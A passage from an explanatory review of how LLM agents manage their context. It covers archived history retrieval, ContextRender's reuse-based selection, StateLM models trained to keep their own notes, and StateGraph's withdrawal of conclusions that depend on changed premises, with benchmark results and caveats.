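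In this study, summaries shortened the agent's prompt but increased the total number of tokens, because each summary required an extra call that read the full history.

### Keeping the full record within reach

An agent can avoid permanently losing facts by keeping its full record outside the context. When a summary replaces the history, anything it omits is unrecoverable, so *Context as an Environment* (2026) lets the model write small programs that search the stored history. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) gives the model a list of archived items that it can restore. *CarryOn* (2026) combines a short state with pieces of the original record. In one example, the state specifies that seven coworkers should each get $20, and the record supplies their account numbers.

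The software still has to select what to show at each step. In the roommate example, from *ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026), the agent had looked up the addresses at turn 8 and needed the last one at turn 18. Selecting recent results would have dropped the list, and selecting results similar to the current step favoured information about payments. ContextRender raises a result's priority each time a later step reuses a value from it. The agent had already used two other addresses from the list, so the list stays in the context.

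With a limit of 6,000 tokens of history, this method outperformed passing on the full history in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by a relative 2.9% to 8.5%. It cost 10.2% to 32.2% less. However, past use is an imperfect guide to future use, so a fact that the agent first needs late in a task may still be missing.

### Models that manage their own notes

A model can also learn to decide for itself what to keep. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained versions of Qwen3 called StateLM to read a long text in pieces, write notes and delete the original pieces from their context. The models first learned by imitating a stronger model, and some versions then improved through reinforcement learning.

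| Task and average length of input | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about past chats, 115,000 tokens | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| Research across many documents, 552,000 tokens | 5.5% | 52.7% |

The second row overstates the benefit of discarding old text. The average input was more than four times as long as Qwen3-14B's 128,000-token window, so the ordinary model could not have read all of it. Most of the chats did fit, so the ten-point gain there is better evidence that a cleaner context helps. Notes brought no gain in finding one sentence in a text of 32,000 tokens, where the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model was right every time and its StateLM version was right 95% of the time.

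Smaller models needed the training to use the tools well. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen3-14B the same tools and detailed instructions, it answered at most 30% of questions about long documents correctly, often because its context overflowed. The trained version, StateLM-14B, answered 77% to 84% correctly. But a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 55.3% on the research task with the tools alone, so stronger models may need little or no special training to manage their notes.

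Good notes can still go out of date, as the file-lock experiments showed. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) examines a harder case, in which a note is wrong because something it relied on has changed. An agent notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a meeting at three is possible, and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. A system that corrects only the contradicted note will update its record of the user's availability but may still schedule the meeting.

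The StateGraph system records which notes depend on others. It tests each link by asking a language model whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise were false. When a premise changes, the system withdraws the conclusions that have no other support and blocks actions based on them. It scored 6.9 percentage points higher than an existing memory system at identifying affected notes one step away from the change, and 26 points higher for notes at least three steps away. The researchers wrote all 50 test cases, so the gain may be smaller on real conversations. Each case took StateGraph 92 seconds and 12,500 tokens, compared with 45 seconds and 3,500 tokens for a simple search of stored notes.
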